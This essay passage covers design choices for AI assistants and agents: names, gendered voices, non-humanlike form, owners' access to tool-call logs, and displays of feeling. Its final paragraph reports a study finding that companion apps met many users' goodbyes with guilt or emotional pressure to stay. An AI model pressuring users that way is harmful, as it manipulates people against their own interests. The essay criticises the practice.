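A servant's name can affect people who share it. After Amazon called its assistant Alexa, parents of girls with that name reported that other children teased their daughters by giving them orders. The number of American babies named Alexa fell from about 6,000 in 2015 to about 1,300 in 2020, though other causes may have contributed. A supplier can avoid the problem by choosing a word that nobody uses as a name.

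Voice raises a similar issue. *I'd Blush If I Could*, a 2019 UNESCO report named after the reply Siri's female voice once gave to a sexual insult, argued that obedient female assistants reinforce the idea that women should serve. Evidence that they change how people treat women is limited, but suppliers have little reason to take the risk. In a 2021 study of 234 people by Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues, listeners applied gender stereotypes to the assistants but trusted a gender-ambiguous voice about as much as a male or female one. The same year, Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in American English and asked users to choose.

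Bryson also wants robots to look as little like people as possible, and owners to have access to the underlying program as well as the friendly interface. A household robot needs arms that can reach human cupboards, but it can do the work without a face. The software equivalent of access to the program is access to the list of tool calls behind an agent's summary. She accepts that some lonely people may benefit from a machine's company, so a sensible supplier would let users turn on a more sociable manner and leave it off for errands.

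Displays of feeling matter most among these choices, because they affect what users think they owe the agent. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) defend the Emotional Alignment Design Policy, under which an AI system should prompt emotional reactions that fit its actual moral status. An agent without feelings shouldn't make its user pity it, and one that might have feelings shouldn't seem like a mere object. When nobody knows whether an agent has feelings, its behaviour should reflect that doubt, for instance by giving an uncertain answer if the user asks whether it minds being switched off.

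Suppliers have a commercial reason to break this rule. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with guilt or other emotional pressure to stay. An agent that serves the father can apologise for a late delivery, because he then learns that something went wrong and that it wasn't his fault. When he says good night, it can wish him good night, but it shouldn't say it will be lonely until morning.
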